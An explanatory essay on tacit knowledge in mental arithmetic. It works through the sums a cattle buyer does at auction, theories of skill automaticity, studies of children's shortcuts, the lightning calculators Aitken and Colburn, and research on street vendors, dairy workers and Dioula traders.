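# Tacit knowledge in calculation: experts who cannot explain how they compute, from cattle auctions to AI models

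## A cattle buyer's sum and the ways to do it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but cannot fully put into words. The standard example is riding a bicycle. People learn it by riding, and Commoncog's *Tacit knowledge is a real thing* points out that a description of the movements is of little help to a beginner. Tacit knowledge also occurs in mental arithmetic, which may seem surprising because schools teach arithmetic as a series of steps. Some people calculate quickly and correctly but cannot say how, and others describe a method that does not match what they did. Researchers have found this in human experts and, more recently, in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can add two numbers by one method and describe another.

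A cattle buyer at auction always does the same multiplication and has only a few seconds to do it.

### In the sale ring

*The Local Livestock Sale Barn* (Frasier, Herrick and Herrick, 2005) describes sales in western Nebraska, where buyers sit in tiered seats around a ring that holds ten to twenty animals and nod or move a finger to accept a price. The auctioneer chants two numbers, the bid he has and the bid he wants next, with filler words in between. *At the Sale Barn*, a lesson for schoolchildren from Oklahoma Ag in the Classroom, notes that the filler gives the auctioneer and the bidders a moment to think, though that moment must be short.

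For most beef cattle those numbers are dollars per hundredweight (cwt), or 100 lb of live animal. At $150 per hundredweight, a 600-lb calf costs $900. In the older barns the buyer also had to judge the weight by eye, since most animals were weighed only after the sale. By 2005 the ring itself was the scale, as Frasier and colleagues report, so the buyer knew the weight before he bid and only had to multiply.

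He needs the result because the price per hundredweight is a poor guide to the total cost. At the Oklahoma City sale of 17 August 2026, steers averaging 415 lb brought $480.17 per hundredweight, according to the Oklahoma Department of Agriculture, Food & Forestry's *Oklahoma Market Report* (2026). The US Department of Agriculture's *Oklahoma National Stockyards Feeder Cattle* (2026) lists steers averaging 937 lb at $310.18 for the same sale. The heavier steer costs about $2,906 and the lighter one about $1,993, even though the lighter one's price per hundredweight is much higher.

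Traders who sell one animal to buy another therefore compare them in dollars per head. In Beef Magazine (2023), the columnist Doug Ferguson gives the example of an animal weighing in the low 800s of pounds that would swap for one in the high 900s at the same dollars per head. Small differences in the price per pound matter too. North Dakota State University describes two neighbours who each sold 30 calves averaging 650 lb, one at $1.11 a pound and the other at $1.15. The four-cent difference came to $26 a head, or $780 for the 30 calves.

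### One lot

In *Cattle Auction*, a post on a forum for tractor owners, Meriasek asked about a lot that had just sold on television: 80 weaned steer calves, 585 lb, $131.50. Meriasek wondered whether the price was per animal, which would make the total 131.50 × 80, or $10,520. The price was per hundredweight (100 lb). The calves averaged 585 lb, or 5.85 hundredweight, so each cost 5.85 × $131.50, or about $769.28, and all 80 cost $61,542.

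The price in the question is old, but it will do for the arithmetic. Meriasek joined the forum in December 2009, so the question is no older than that, and the market price has nearly tripled since it was asked. On 17 August 2026, USDA recorded 20 steers averaging 584 lb at $384.43 per hundredweight. At that price, the 585-lb calves would cost $2,248.92 each, and the lot would cost almost $180,000.

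A hypothetical buyer knows the cost per head as soon as the auctioneer calls $131.50. When a neighbour asks how he got it, he can only answer that he knows. People in the trade do say things that come close. In his column *A calculator is still a good practical tool*, Jerry Nine, a lifelong Oklahoma cattleman, says that he can figure quickly in his head. He doesn't explain his method, though nobody had asked him to.

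In *Calculating Cattle Prices in your head!* (2013), a thread on the Irish forum Boards.ie, a beginner asked whether regular buyers at the ring really multiply 500 kg by €2.17 or just pay what they think the animal is worth. Some posters replied with arithmetic. One buyer of young cattle said he has a figure in his head when the animal comes in and sticks to it. Another poster passed on an old hand's advice to forget the weight and look at the animal. These remarks are casual, and several are about what an animal is worth rather than what it costs at a given bid. None comes from a buyer who tried to explain his sum and failed. But they suggest that buyers at the same ring decide what to bid in quite different ways.

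### Four procedures for the same sum

A procedure here means the actual sequence of steps a person or machine takes to get from a question to an answer. The imaginary buyer could use at least four different procedures to reach his figure.

The buyer might do in his head what pupils do on paper. Oklahoma Ag in the Classroom teaches them to divide the price by 100 and multiply by the weight, which here means 585 × 1.315. The partial products are 585, 175.50, 5.85 and 2.925, which add up to 769.275. This is easy with a pencil, but without one the buyer has to remember each partial product while the auctioneer keeps calling numbers.

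Rounding the weight makes the sum easier. If the calves weighed 600 lb, they would cost 6 × $131.50, or $789, which most people can work out. The extra 15 lb would cost $19.73, and subtracting that leaves $769.27 (the missing cent comes from rounding the correction). One of the Irish replies recommends a similar method. For a 500-kg animal, the buyer halves the price per kilo and moves the decimal point three places to the right, so €2.17 becomes €1,085. For 750 kg, the buyer adds half as much again.

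A buyer who has followed the bidding from the start has less to calculate. Suppose he worked out at the opening bid of $130 per hundredweight that each animal would cost $760.50. Every 50-cent increase in the bid adds $2.925 a head, so three bids later the cost is $769.28, and he has only had to add. A farmer in the Irish thread plans his purchases in a similar way. He expects each bull to give a 290-kg carcass, worth about €1,100 at €3.80 a kilo, and he adds €29 for every 10 cents the price rises above that.

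Or the buyer may hardly calculate at all. He has seen hundreds of 600-lb calves sell at $130, and he knows them as $780 calves the way other people know that seven eights are fifty-six. Today's calves are a little lighter and the bid is a little higher, so he lowers the figure to "about 770". Some people know a great many such facts and recognise numbers that others would have to work out. The New York Review of Books quotes the mental calculator William Klein on the number 3,844, which most people see as four digits in a row: "But I say, 'Hi, 62 squared.'" A cattle buyer would know far fewer, but he needs only those for the weights and prices he meets every week.

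All four procedures give $770 to the nearest ten dollars, and three of them agree to within a cent. So the person in the next seat learns nothing about the procedure from hearing the right answer, even repeatedly.

### Errors and timing

Wrong answers are more useful, because each procedure is prone to its own mistakes. The table lists some mistakes on the same lot, where the correct figure is $769.28.

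| Slip | Cost per head | Procedure it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets to carry a 1 into the hundreds | $669.28 | Written multiplication |
| Forgets to take off the 15 lb | $789.00 | Rounding and correcting |
| Adds the 15 lb instead of taking it off | $808.73 | Rounding and correcting |
| Misses one 50-cent bid | $766.35 | Updating with the bid |
| Leaves the remembered figure as it was | $780.00 | Recall and adjustment |

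A single wrong answer can still mislead an observer, who needs to see several answers in a row. A buyer who multiplies in full but drops the last half-cent and uses $1.31 a pound also arrives at $766.35. One who misreads the scale as 600 lb gets $789 even if he multiplies correctly. If the buyer updates his total with each bid, a missed step will leave him $2.93 too low at every later bid on that lot. On a 900-lb steer, the same lapse will leave him $4.50 too low. A buyer who multiplies afresh each time has no reason to repeat his error.

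Meriasek's thread contains a real error to try this on. A member who signs himself Ken Sweet explained that $131.50 per hundredweight is $1.3150 a pound, multiplied by 585 lb, and gave the result as $792.27 a head. That is $23 too high. He is unlikely to have misread the price or the weight, since the price would have had to be $135.43 or the weight about 602.5 lb. His cents match the correct answer, $769.275, with the last half-cent cut off. A forgotten correction would have left $789.00 and a missed bid $766.35, neither of which has the same cents. Most likely Sweet, or his calculator, carried out the whole multiplication and the dollars went wrong in adding up or copying out, though we can't tell which. Unlike the silent buyer, Sweet gave a sound explanation but a wrong answer.

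The school worksheet from Oklahoma Ag in the Classroom contains a second example. It asks for the average price per head of 15 cattle that averaged 389 lb and cost $3,244.95 in total, and gives the answer as $216.33. The division is correct, but the price is far too low. The problem just before it has a 389-lb heifer at $216 per *hundredweight*, which comes to $840.24. Whoever wrote the problem seems to have multiplied a price per hundredweight by the number of cattle and left out the weight, which is the same misunderstanding as in Meriasek's question. With the weight included, the 15 cattle cost about $12,623. The wrong total lets us make a fair guess at how the writer did the sum, even though nobody observed it.

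Experts should make few errors, but the time they take can also help show which method they use. A buyer who rounds should be quicker with 600-lb calves, which need no correction, than with 585-lb ones. If he updates his last answer as the price rises, the weight should hardly matter once bidding is under way, but he should falter when the price jumps from $131.50 to $134.25, or when somebody asks about a lot whose bidding he has not followed. Recall should be quick within the range he usually buys and poor outside it. Full mental multiplication should take longer with every extra digit. These tests don't require the buyer to explain his method, but they do assume that he keeps to one. A sensible buyer may instead remember the answers for easy lots and round the awkward ones, in which case averaging his times over a whole afternoon would hide the difference.

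### Buyers who leave the sum to something else

A buyer may also have no figure in his head. Nine, who is proud of his own quickness, assures his readers that "quite a few buyers" do not know the price per head until they work it out on a calculator. He attributes this to the speed of the bidding, and a few lines later he changes "quite a few" to "most". This is his impression, and he gives no count. Ferguson describes something similar in Beef Magazine's *Insight from a cattle auction* (2023). His daughter had been going to sales with him for three years, but the dollars per head still shocked her when she keyed the day's prices into her calculator.

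Nine also had an aid more relevant to the present question, a card he wrote out beforehand with the highest price he could give at each weight, in steps of 20 lb. He worked these prices out from the most his client would pay per head. For a limit of $770 a head, such a card would read $137.50 per hundredweight at 560 lb, $132.76 at 580 lb and $128.33 at 600 lb. When the 585-lb calves come in, the buyer looks between the last two entries, takes the bid at $131.50 and lets $132 go. He did the divisions at home and only compares two numbers at the ring, though a bystander would think he was multiplying very fast.

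Ferguson warns that traders who get their costs slightly wrong will carry a card that is off by perhaps five or seven cents, and then give away $5 to $25 a head. The mistake recurs lot after lot, however calm and quick the buyer is, because he made it before the sale began.

### Four ways of being unable to explain

*Knowing how* means being able to do something, while *knowing that* means knowing a fact one can state. The imaginary buyer who cannot answer his neighbour knows how to price a calf. He may also know that weight times price gives the cost, but not know that he gets there by adding $2.93 a bid. A *verbal report* is what a person says about their own thinking, during a task or after it. Both "I just know" and "I multiply it out" are verbal reports.

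Commoncog defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that words alone cannot capture. The definition used here is weaker and requires only that the person who has the knowledge cannot explain it. All four procedures above can be described in a few sentences, so if the cattle buyer is using one of them, his inability to explain it does not mean that words cannot capture it.

The buyer's silence could have several causes. He may lack the words. In that case, he keeps a running total and could notice himself doing it, but he has never had to describe it, and "a feel for the price" is the only phrase he has picked up from the trade. A questioner could learn a lot about his method by asking him to go slowly, or by reading out the four procedures and letting him pick the one he uses.

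Another buyer once knew his rule but has forgotten it. He learned, perhaps from his father, to take off a set amount for every 5 lb under 600, and he recited this to himself at his first sales. After twenty years, he gets the answer without reciting anything. He may be able to recover the rule from his father or an old notebook, but he may have switched to a quicker method since then without noticing.

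Some people never had access to the steps. *Bright and dull cows remastered* (2025) offers an example from veterinary training. Students learn to class a cow as bright or dull well enough that a vet from Illinois and a vet from Fort Collins, Colorado, will agree about the same cow. If they learn the category from cases, without a definition, they have no forgotten rule that questioning could recover. *Guessing the ring* describes something similar with prices. At twelve, its writer would have felt that something was wrong if a 500-lb steer sold for the same price per pound as a 900-lb one, before he could have said why. He can now explain that buyers pay more per pound for light cattle because they plan to add weight and sell them later. That explains the market, but not how a boy who didn't know the explanation could tell that the price was off, and the grown man may understand that no better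 than anyone else.

The last possibility is that the buyer sincerely explains his method but is mistaken. He tells his neighbour that he multiplies the weight by the price, as he learned to do at school. Yet his errors are of $2.93 or twice that, and he is lost for a moment when the bidding jumps. The method he describes gives the correct cost per head, but it isn't the one he uses. A mistaken explanation is harder to notice than a missing one, because the neighbour who tries the method will get $769.28 and take that as confirmation.

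## How practice makes a calculation fast and hard to describe

The cattle buyer no longer needs to recite his father's rule, and most adults have gone through the same change with small numbers. Children first add 5 and 3 by counting, which is slow but reliable. Some years later, they know the answer is 8 without counting. Psychologists call this end state *automaticity*. The practised skill is fast, takes little attention and has few steps that the person can report.

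Two theories from the 1980s explain the change differently. Anderson's *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982) argued that practice merges the steps of a method into fewer and larger ones. Logan's *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988) argued that practised people stop using the method and remember the answers instead. Both psychologists mainly wanted to explain why practice makes people faster, but their theories also have consequences for what a practised person could truthfully say about a calculation.

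### Steps that merge

In Anderson's account, beginners know a method only as a set of facts, such as a rule in a textbook. To apply the method, they must hold the rule in working memory (the small amount a person can keep in mind at once), fit it to the problem and remember how far they have got. They often repeat the rule to themselves to keep it available. They also lose intermediate results and have to work them out again.

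Anderson recorded a geometry student doing this. The student had just read that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match. On the first problem that needed this rule, he went back to its wording twice, paused repeatedly and matched the sides and the angle one at a time. After four more problems, he met another that needed the rule and named it "right off the top of my head", without reciting it or checking its parts aloud.

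This change is called *knowledge compilation*. Anderson describes a skill as a set of rules of the form IF this is the situation, THEN do that. Each rule acts when its IF part matches what is in working memory. With practice, composition joins rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule, and proceduralization writes a remembered fact into a rule so the person no longer has to recall it. Someone dialling Mary's number, 432-2815, for the first time recalls it and dials one digit after another. With practice he acquires a rule that dials 4 and then 3. Eventually he has a rule that dials all seven digits whenever he wants to reach Mary, which is fast but works only for calling her.

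The rounding method from the sale ring could compile in the same way. At first the buyer rounds a 585-lb calf up to 600 lb and has to work out that the extra 15 lb comes to $19.50 at $130 per hundredweight, or roughly $20. After many such lots he may have a single rule: IF the calves weigh about 585 lb and the bid is near $130, THEN take six times the bid, less 20. At $131.50 this gives $769. He would no longer hold the 15 lb or the $19.50 in working memory. If people can report only what they hold there, he can tell his neighbour that he takes off 20, but he may not know why.

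Practice can merge rules only while the whole IF part of the merged rule fits into working memory. If each round of practice joined neighbouring pairs, sixteen steps would shrink to eight, then four, then two, but the IF part would grow with each merger. A long calculation should therefore remain divided into more than one step, and the expert should still be able to report the results passed between steps.

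Anderson also says that compiling a rule does not erase the facts behind it. People occasionally find that they can dial a phone number but not recite it, and he suspects that they forgot the stated version because they stopped using it. If so, a buyer would lose the ability to explain his rule only if he both compiled it and stopped putting it into words. A buyer who taught the rule to his son every Saturday might be just as fast and still able to explain it.

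### Answers that come from memory

In Logan's *instance theory*, the method never changes. Each time a person solves a problem, he stores a separate memory trace of that occasion, including the answer. When the same problem comes up again, he starts retrieving every trace and working through the method at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. A beginner has no traces, so his answer always comes from the method.

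As practice adds traces, the first one retrieved tends to arrive sooner, even though no single trace gets faster. Suppose that retrieving a trace takes either 1 second or 3 seconds, with equal chances. With one trace, the buyer waits 2 seconds on average. With two, he waits 3 seconds only if both are slow, which happens one time in four, so his average falls to 1.5 seconds. With three, it is 1.25 seconds. Each new trace helps less than the one before, because at least one of the earlier traces is probably already fast.

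This flattening curve is typical of practice in general. Researchers have found it in tasks from rolling cigars to proving theorems, and many treat it as a law, the *power law of practice*:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the time a person takes and N is the number of practice trials. The constant a is the shortest time that practice can approach, perhaps the time it takes to take in the question and speak the answer. The constant b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets how quickly it does so. Logan shows that a race between memories produces such a curve. In the simplest case, where retrieval times follow an exponential distribution (many short times and a few long ones), the average retrieval time for the fastest of N traces is the average for one trace divided by N, so c equals 1. Most measured values of c are smaller, and Logan suggests that people fail to store or retrieve some occasions,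 which would slow the improvement.

The table shows the times for a floor of 0.5 seconds and a removable 2 seconds.

| Traces (N) | Seconds if c = 1 | Seconds if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Recall replaces the method surprisingly early. If multiplying takes a buyer 6 seconds on average and recalling one trace takes 2, then on the same exponential assumption a single trace finishes before the multiplication three times out of four, and at least one of ten traces does so thirty times out of thirty-one. The buyer is no better at multiplying than before, but he usually recalls the answer before he finishes working it out.

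### Where the two accounts conflict

If the buyer retrieves his figure in one step, he has no intermediate steps to report, and "I just know" is a complete and accurate answer. He can still multiply, just as adults can still add by counting. If his neighbour presses him for a method, he may describe the multiplication he learned at school and be wrong about how he priced this lot. The same kind of explanation would be more accurate from a buyer with a compiled rule, because his rule developed from that method, even though he no longer takes the steps separately.

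Unfamiliar numbers should help to show whether a buyer relies on memory or on a general compiled rule. A buyer who relies on memory has nothing to retrieve for a weight he has never priced, so he should slow down, go back to the method and be able to say what he is doing. A buyer with a general rule should stay fast and be no better able to explain how he calculates. The test is not decisive, because compiled rules can be as narrow as the one for Mary's number, and a buyer with a rule that narrow could also slow down.

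Logan thinks the theories suit different tasks and accepts that people probably learn in more than one way, but he doubts that steps merge in arithmetic. He had people practise alphabet arithmetic, in which they count on from a letter (A + 2 = C). They went straight from counting by ones to remembering the answers. If their steps had merged, they might have counted by twos and then fours in between.

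Timothy Rickard, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, found a similar change with invented arithmetic problems. By about the sixtieth exposure to each problem, people had switched entirely to memory, and what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised. But the power law fitted his data only when he separated the trials on which people calculated from those on which they remembered. He counts this against the instance theory, so memory may not have taken over through the kind of race that the theory describes.

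A cattle buyer is unlikely to meet every problem sixty times. Between 400 and 900 lb there are 101 weights in steps of 5 lb, and over a $20 range there are 41 bids in steps of 50 cents. That makes 4,141 combinations, or nearly 250,000 prices to work out if he met each one sixty times. He may well know the common round ones by heart, but for 585 lb at $131.50 he probably still has to calculate from a remembered figure, so both theories may apply to the same problem.

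### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

Both theories start with a person who knows a method, uses it step by step and later no longer needs to go through the steps. People can also start using a new method without being able to say that they are using it. Siegler and Stern (1998) observed this in children in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*.

*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment in which German second graders solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or can notice that the fives cancel and say 18 at once. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. In the first session, 31 of the 39 children did not use the shortcut, and the experiment continued with those 31. In four of the later sessions, one group received 20 problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other received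 10 of these and 10 problems such as 18 + 5 − 7, where the shortcut does not help.

After each problem the child said how he had solved it, and the researchers compared his account with his time and a videotape. If he answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of working anything out and said he had not added or subtracted, they classed the answer as a reported shortcut. If he was just as fast and showed no sign of working, but said he had added and subtracted, they classed it as an unconscious shortcut. They classed it as full calculation if he took 8 seconds or more and his behaviour and words showed that he had added and subtracted.

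Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported it. They took an average of 12 seconds per problem on the three problems before their first unconscious use, and under 3 seconds on the problem where they first used it. Siegler and Stern found that 80% of the children who received only problems where the shortcut applied reported it within five trials of first using it. On the last three problems before they reported it, these children used it unconsciously 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment.

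Part of the drop from 12 seconds to 3 comes from the definition, since an answer had to take no more than 4 seconds to count as a shortcut. But the definition does not explain why the earlier answers took 12 seconds. If the children had only been getting gradually better at adding and subtracting, those times should have been closer to the cut-off. Most of the children described the shortcut a few problems later, so they did not lack the words for it. A child might have noticed the trick and kept quiet because it felt like cheating. The timings can't rule this out, but the child would have had to get over that feeling within about five problems.

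These results complicate the idea that practice makes a skill harder to describe. The children used the shortcut before they could describe it, and a little more use made them able to. Siegler and Araya built a computer model in which a strategy becomes reportable once the number of uses, multiplied by the average time it takes, passes a threshold. Four uses of a 3-second shortcut then count as much as one 12-second calculation. The model reproduced the main results, though they had designed it to do so. Taken literally, it would make a buyer's quick method easier to report with every sale. Perhaps the ability to report a method grows over its first few uses and fades over the following years, but an eight-week study of schoolchildren cannot show whether it does.

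### Aitken's plans and leaps

Alexander Craig Aitken, professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, was one of the fastest mental calculators on record and much better than most at describing what he did. *An Exceptional Talent for Calculative Thinking* (Hunter, 1962) reports a year of interviews and letters in which Aitken converted fractions to decimals and then explained how.

When Aitken was asked for 1/851 as a decimal, he immediately noticed that 851 is 23 × 37. He knew that 1/37 is 0.027027…, so he divided that by 23, three digits at a time. He knew before he started that the digits would repeat after 66 places, because 1/37 repeats every 3 places and 1/23 every 22, and 66 is the smallest number divisible by both 3 and 22. Anyone can follow this plan and check it on paper.

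The explanation leaves out the working that most people would find hardest. One step requires dividing 4,027 by 23, and Aitken saw "in a flash" that the answer was 175 with remainder 2. Hunter calls this a leap, in which the calculator gets from one number to the next with no conscious steps in between and no sense of time passing. For Aitken, 9 × 12,345 led to 111,105 as directly as 3 × 4 leads to 12. When somebody mentioned the year 1961, he saw that it was 37 × 53, and also 44² + 5² and 40² + 19². He had to make an effort *not* to see such things, and on walks he tried to stop himself factorising the number plates of passing cars.

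He also chose his plans by leaps. He knew several ways to work out most fractions and chose one without comparing them first, though he could usually justify the choice afterwards. He said he saw "at a glance" that one method would be better. When he explained that dividing by 23 was convenient, he gave a good reason for the plan, but he may not have arrived at it that way.

Aitken also had little to observe while he worked. He did not see or hear the numbers. He could visualise them if he had to, but he said it would have slowed him down. Hunter compares him to a fluent talker, who knows what he means to say without first hearing the words in his head. Sometimes Aitken could not even tell whether he was calculating. After he produced the decimal for 1/43 by an ingenious division, he added that "perhaps it is memory as much as calculation". In Logan's theory, memory and calculation race to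 produce an answer, and even Aitken could not say which had produced this one.

Hunter relied heavily on Aitken's own account, but the recordings support it in places. Asked for 1/697, Aitken began with ordinary long division, took 12 seconds to say "point 0, 0, 1, 4" at an uneven pace, and gave up. Then he noticed that 697 is 17 × 41, started again by dividing 1/41 by 17, and gave eight digits at a steady one per second. His pace changed at the point where he said he had switched methods. The problems he described as difficult were also usually the ones on which he had spoken irregularly.

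The leaps came from practice. Aitken was unremarkable at arithmetic until he was about thirteen, when a teacher showed the class that 47² is 50 × 44 plus 9. He went home and practised, and kept practising for four years. He recalled that he had to think hard about what he was doing during those years, and that what he gained sank "deeper and deeper into the subconscious". Hunter saw the start of this process in ordinary people. He taught about seventy students to multiply numbers such as 123 and 456 from left to right, adding each partial product to a running total. After some practice, a few of them found that they had jumped from one total to the next without noticing the multiplication or the addition. They did not trust these jumps, and some lost their place in the calculation when they went back to check.

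### Colburn, the mental abacus and Gamm

Few calculators have left accounts as full as Aitken's. Zerah Colburn, born in Vermont in 1804, was performing in Europe at the age of eight. People who saw him in London wrote that he insisted he did not know how the answers came to him. In a memoir of 1833, he explained that he had factored numbers by using their last two digits to narrow down the possible endings of the factors. We can't tell from the memoir whether he came to understand his method better as he grew older or worked out as an adult what he must have done as a boy.

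Yet the young Colburn could explain some of his multiplications. MacTutor's *Memory, mental arithmetic and mathematics*, an article in a history archive at the University of St Andrews, describes how he hesitated when asked for the square of 4,395. He explained that he did not like multiplying four figures by four, so he had squared 293 and multiplied the result by 15 twice. Since 4,395 is 293 × 15, this gives the right answer, 19,316,025. For 21,734 × 543 he had multiplied 65,202 by 181, moving a factor of 3 from 543 to 21,734. Like Aitken, he could describe how he had rearranged the problem, but he did not say how he had squared 293.

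Users of the *mental abacus* have an explicit method but carry it out in pictures. They learn to add by moving beads on a real abacus, and with practice they move imagined beads instead. If a person calculates in words, handling other words at the same time should disrupt the calculation. Michael Frank and David Barner tested this with trained children in India in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012). Competing language disturbed the children relatively little, while it clearly disturbed people without the training. The children also seemed to store the imagined abacus column by column, which would help them fit it into visual memory.

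A calculation can therefore run largely without words and still be easy to describe. Teachers had explained the bead movements to the children, and a child who pictures a column of beads can presumably say which ones he moved. Aitken had no such picture, but he could report his plan because he understood the algebra behind it.

In *Mental calculation in a prodigy is sustained by right prefrontal and medial temporal areas* (2001), Mauro Pesenti and colleagues compared the brain activity of Rüdiger Gamm, a German calculator who took up mental arithmetic as an adult, with that of people of ordinary skill. Gamm used many of the same brain areas as they did while calculating, and also some that other research links to long-term memory for events. The researchers concluded that he could switch between ordinary short-term storage, which takes effort, and a fast form of long-term storage. This evidence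 comes from only one expert, and the scans show where his brain was active but not what steps he took.

They do fit Aitken's own view that he differed from the man in the street in being able to put a result aside and bring it out again later. He once stopped after 26 digits of 4/47, and for the next 52 seconds he and Hunter discussed where the digits would begin to repeat. Aitken paused for 5 more seconds and then gave the remaining digits correctly. "I know exactly where I was," he said.

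### What a fast calculator can still report

Aitken could name his plan, the results he had put aside and the point he had reached. He could not say how he had got from one result to the next or how he had chosen the plan, and sometimes he did not know whether he had calculated at all. This is roughly what knowledge compilation predicts, since the steps are hidden inside merged rules while the results between them remain available. He may equally have retrieved the results from memory, as Logan's theory suggests, and both processes feel the same to the calculator.

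How much a person can report also depends on how long the calculation is. Aitken's decimals ran to dozens of digits and needed a plan. A cattle buyer's calculation may take only one step, which leaves him no plan or intermediate result to describe, even if he is as observant as Aitken.

Aitken and Colburn both gave their best explanations after something had slowed them down. Colburn explained how he did 4,395² because somebody asked why he had hesitated, and Aitken described his two ways of doing 1/697 after the first had failed. A neighbour who wants to learn the buyer's method might therefore learn more by asking about an odd lot that made him stop and think than by asking about the 585-lb calves. The buyer could probably explain how he priced the odd lot, though he may have used a method he never uses on ordinary calves.

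## What studies of market and workplace arithmetic found

Most people who calculate for a living have had far less schooling than Aitken. From the 1970s on, psychologists studied such people at work, partly to find out whether schools teach arithmetic sensibly. In their best-known study, they tested five children who sold goods on the streets of Recife, in north-eastern Brazil.

### Five young vendors in Recife

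*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, all from very poor families, with between one and eight years of schooling. The child with one year had probably never been taught multiplication, which Recife's public schools introduced in the second or third grade. Some vendors keep a list of ready-made prices (one egg 12 cruzeiros, two eggs 24), but these five had no list and used no pencil.

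The researchers approached the children as customers and asked 63 questions in all, such as what several coconuts would cost or how much change they should get from a 500-cruzeiro note. Some of the purchases were real and others only hypothetical. Within a week, the same interviewer returned with a formal test of 99 questions based on the sums the children had already done. Some were word problems and the rest were bare sums such as 35 × 4. The children now had paper and pencil, but the researchers marked only their spoken answers.

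| Setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Selling in the street | 98.2% |
| Word problems | 73.7% |
| Bare sums | 36.8% |

Every child did the street questions first, and having already worked with these numbers should have helped them on the formal test. But the formal test differed in more than context, because the children could now write, faced an examiner instead of a customer, and had no coconuts in front of them. The percentages can't show which of these changes mattered, and the transcripts are more useful.

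M., a twelve-year-old boy, sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer asked for four, he said that three would be 105, added 30 to make 135, reminded himself that one coconut was 35, and arrived at 140. He seems to have known the price of three already, so he only had to add 35, which he split into 30 and 5. For ten coconuts, he again began with three, added three more to reach 210 and another three to reach 315, then added the last one to get 350. The school method is to write a zero after the 35.

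On the formal test, M. got 35 × 4 wrong. He said that four times five is twenty, carried the 2, added it to the 3 to make 5, multiplied that by four, and wrote 200. He should have added the carried 2 after multiplying the 3, but he added it first, as one does when carrying in addition. Carraher and colleagues report that such mistakes were common because the children confused the school routines for addition and multiplication. At the stall, M. would probably not have charged 200 for four coconuts, since he had just priced three at 105.

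The researchers also asked one vendor how he calculated, as the neighbour had asked the cattle buyer. S., an eleven-year-old who sold watermelon at 50 cruzeiros a kilo, priced six kilos at 300 without a noticeable pause. When the customer asked how he had got that so fast, S. said he had counted one by one, but he then demonstrated by going up two kilos at a time, from 100 to 200 to 300. He could therefore describe a method, but he may have worked it out only to answer the customer. A child who has sold six kilos many times could simply remember the price, as in Logan's account of automaticity.

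In *Written and Oral Mathematics* (1987), the same three researchers tried to separate the effect of writing from that of the setting. They gave sixteen Recife third graders sums in a pretend shop, in word problems and as bare calculations. The children mostly worked aloud in the shop and on paper with the bare calculations, and they were more often right when they worked aloud, whatever the setting. One child took 57 from 252 by first taking away 52, which left 200, and then the other 5. Part of the gap between street and school therefore came from the method the children chose, because bare calculations led them to try written routines they had only half learned.

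### Dairy workers who counted in cases

In *Studying Working Intelligence* (1984), the American psychologist Sylvia Scribner described her study of adults in a milk-processing plant. Assemblers in the cold store filled orders from a form that gave quantities in cases. A case held 16 quarts, so an order for 10 quarts appeared as "1 − 6", meaning one case less six quarts.

Scribner found that experienced assemblers usually filled an order in the way that needed the fewest moves, even when this meant replacing the subtraction on the form with a different sum. For an order written as one case minus six quarts, they took six quarts out of a full case only if there was no quicker way. If a part-filled case nearby held 8 quarts, they added two, and if it held 12, they took two out, moving two quarts instead of six. Ninth-grade students given the same task mostly followed the form's instructions.

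To work like this, an assembler has to see how many quarts are in a case without counting. One of them told Scribner that he never counted and did it all by eye. This sounds like the buyer who "just knows", but an observer can learn from it where to look. If 16 quarts stand in four rows of four, then 8 fill half the case, and an assembler who knows the pattern needs only to see how far it is from the one he wants. Scribner could check this by watching which case he picked and what he moved, whereas a cattle buyer does nothing comparable that a bystander could see.

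The milk delivery drivers also used the case to work out bills. Suppose a quart cost 80 cents and a case $12.80. A driver who had delivered 31 quarts could multiply 31 by 80 cents, or he could charge for two cases and subtract one quart, which gives $25.60 − $0.80 = $24.80. The cattle buyer's rounding method works the same way, with a 600-lb calf in place of the case.

### Dioula traders and multiplication

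In *Mental Arithmetic in Africa and America* (1982), Andrea Petitto and Herbert Ginsburg compared unschooled adults among the Dioula, a trading people of West Africa, with American university students. The Dioula, like the Recife vendors, could break numbers into convenient parts and add them up. Geoffrey Saxe, in *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), counts Petitto's work among studies of people with little schooling who built complex strategies for everyday trade.

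Later writers often cite the Dioula study for its finding about multiplication. A trader could easily add 100 six times to get 600. Adding 6 a hundred times seemed to him a different and much longer job, and he did not use the answer he had just given. Someone who has been to school knows that 6 × 100 and 100 × 6 are equal and does whichever is easier. But a trader has some reason to treat them as different, because six pieces of cloth at 100 francs and a hundred pieces at 6 francs are different purchases, even though they cost the same.

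M.'s coconuts and the Dioula's hundreds depend on the same fact about prices, which is that the cost of some goods bought together is the sum of their costs bought separately:

cost(a + b) = cost(a) + cost(b)

M. used this relation when he priced ten coconuts as three, three, three and one. He probably would not have recognised the formula, and he did not need it. The French mathematician and psychologist Gérard Vergnaud used the term *theorem-in-action* for a mathematical relation that a person's actions follow, whether or not the person has ever stated it.

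A theorem-in-action can be narrower than the theorem in a textbook, and an observer can tell how narrow from the sums a person treats as equivalent, without asking for an explanation. The Dioula relied on the rule for adding costs but not on the rule that a × b equals b × a, at least not with these numbers. The observer may, however, credit a person with more mathematics than he knows. M. may have known that coconuts can be added in any grouping, or only that they can be added in threes.

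### A theorem about seven seeds

Braz Dias and Braz Dias (2020), in *An Understanding of Socially-Constructed Knowledge in the Context of Traditional Game-Playing*, applied Vergnaud's idea to Uril, a board game from Cape Verde. Each player has a row of six pits, and the game starts with four seeds in every pit. A player picks up all the seeds in one of his own pits and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow. If the last seed brings one of the opponent's pits to two or three seeds, he captures them. The first to capture 25 of the 48 seeds wins. People learn mainly by watching. Onlookers gather round each game and joke about bad moves but ask no questions.

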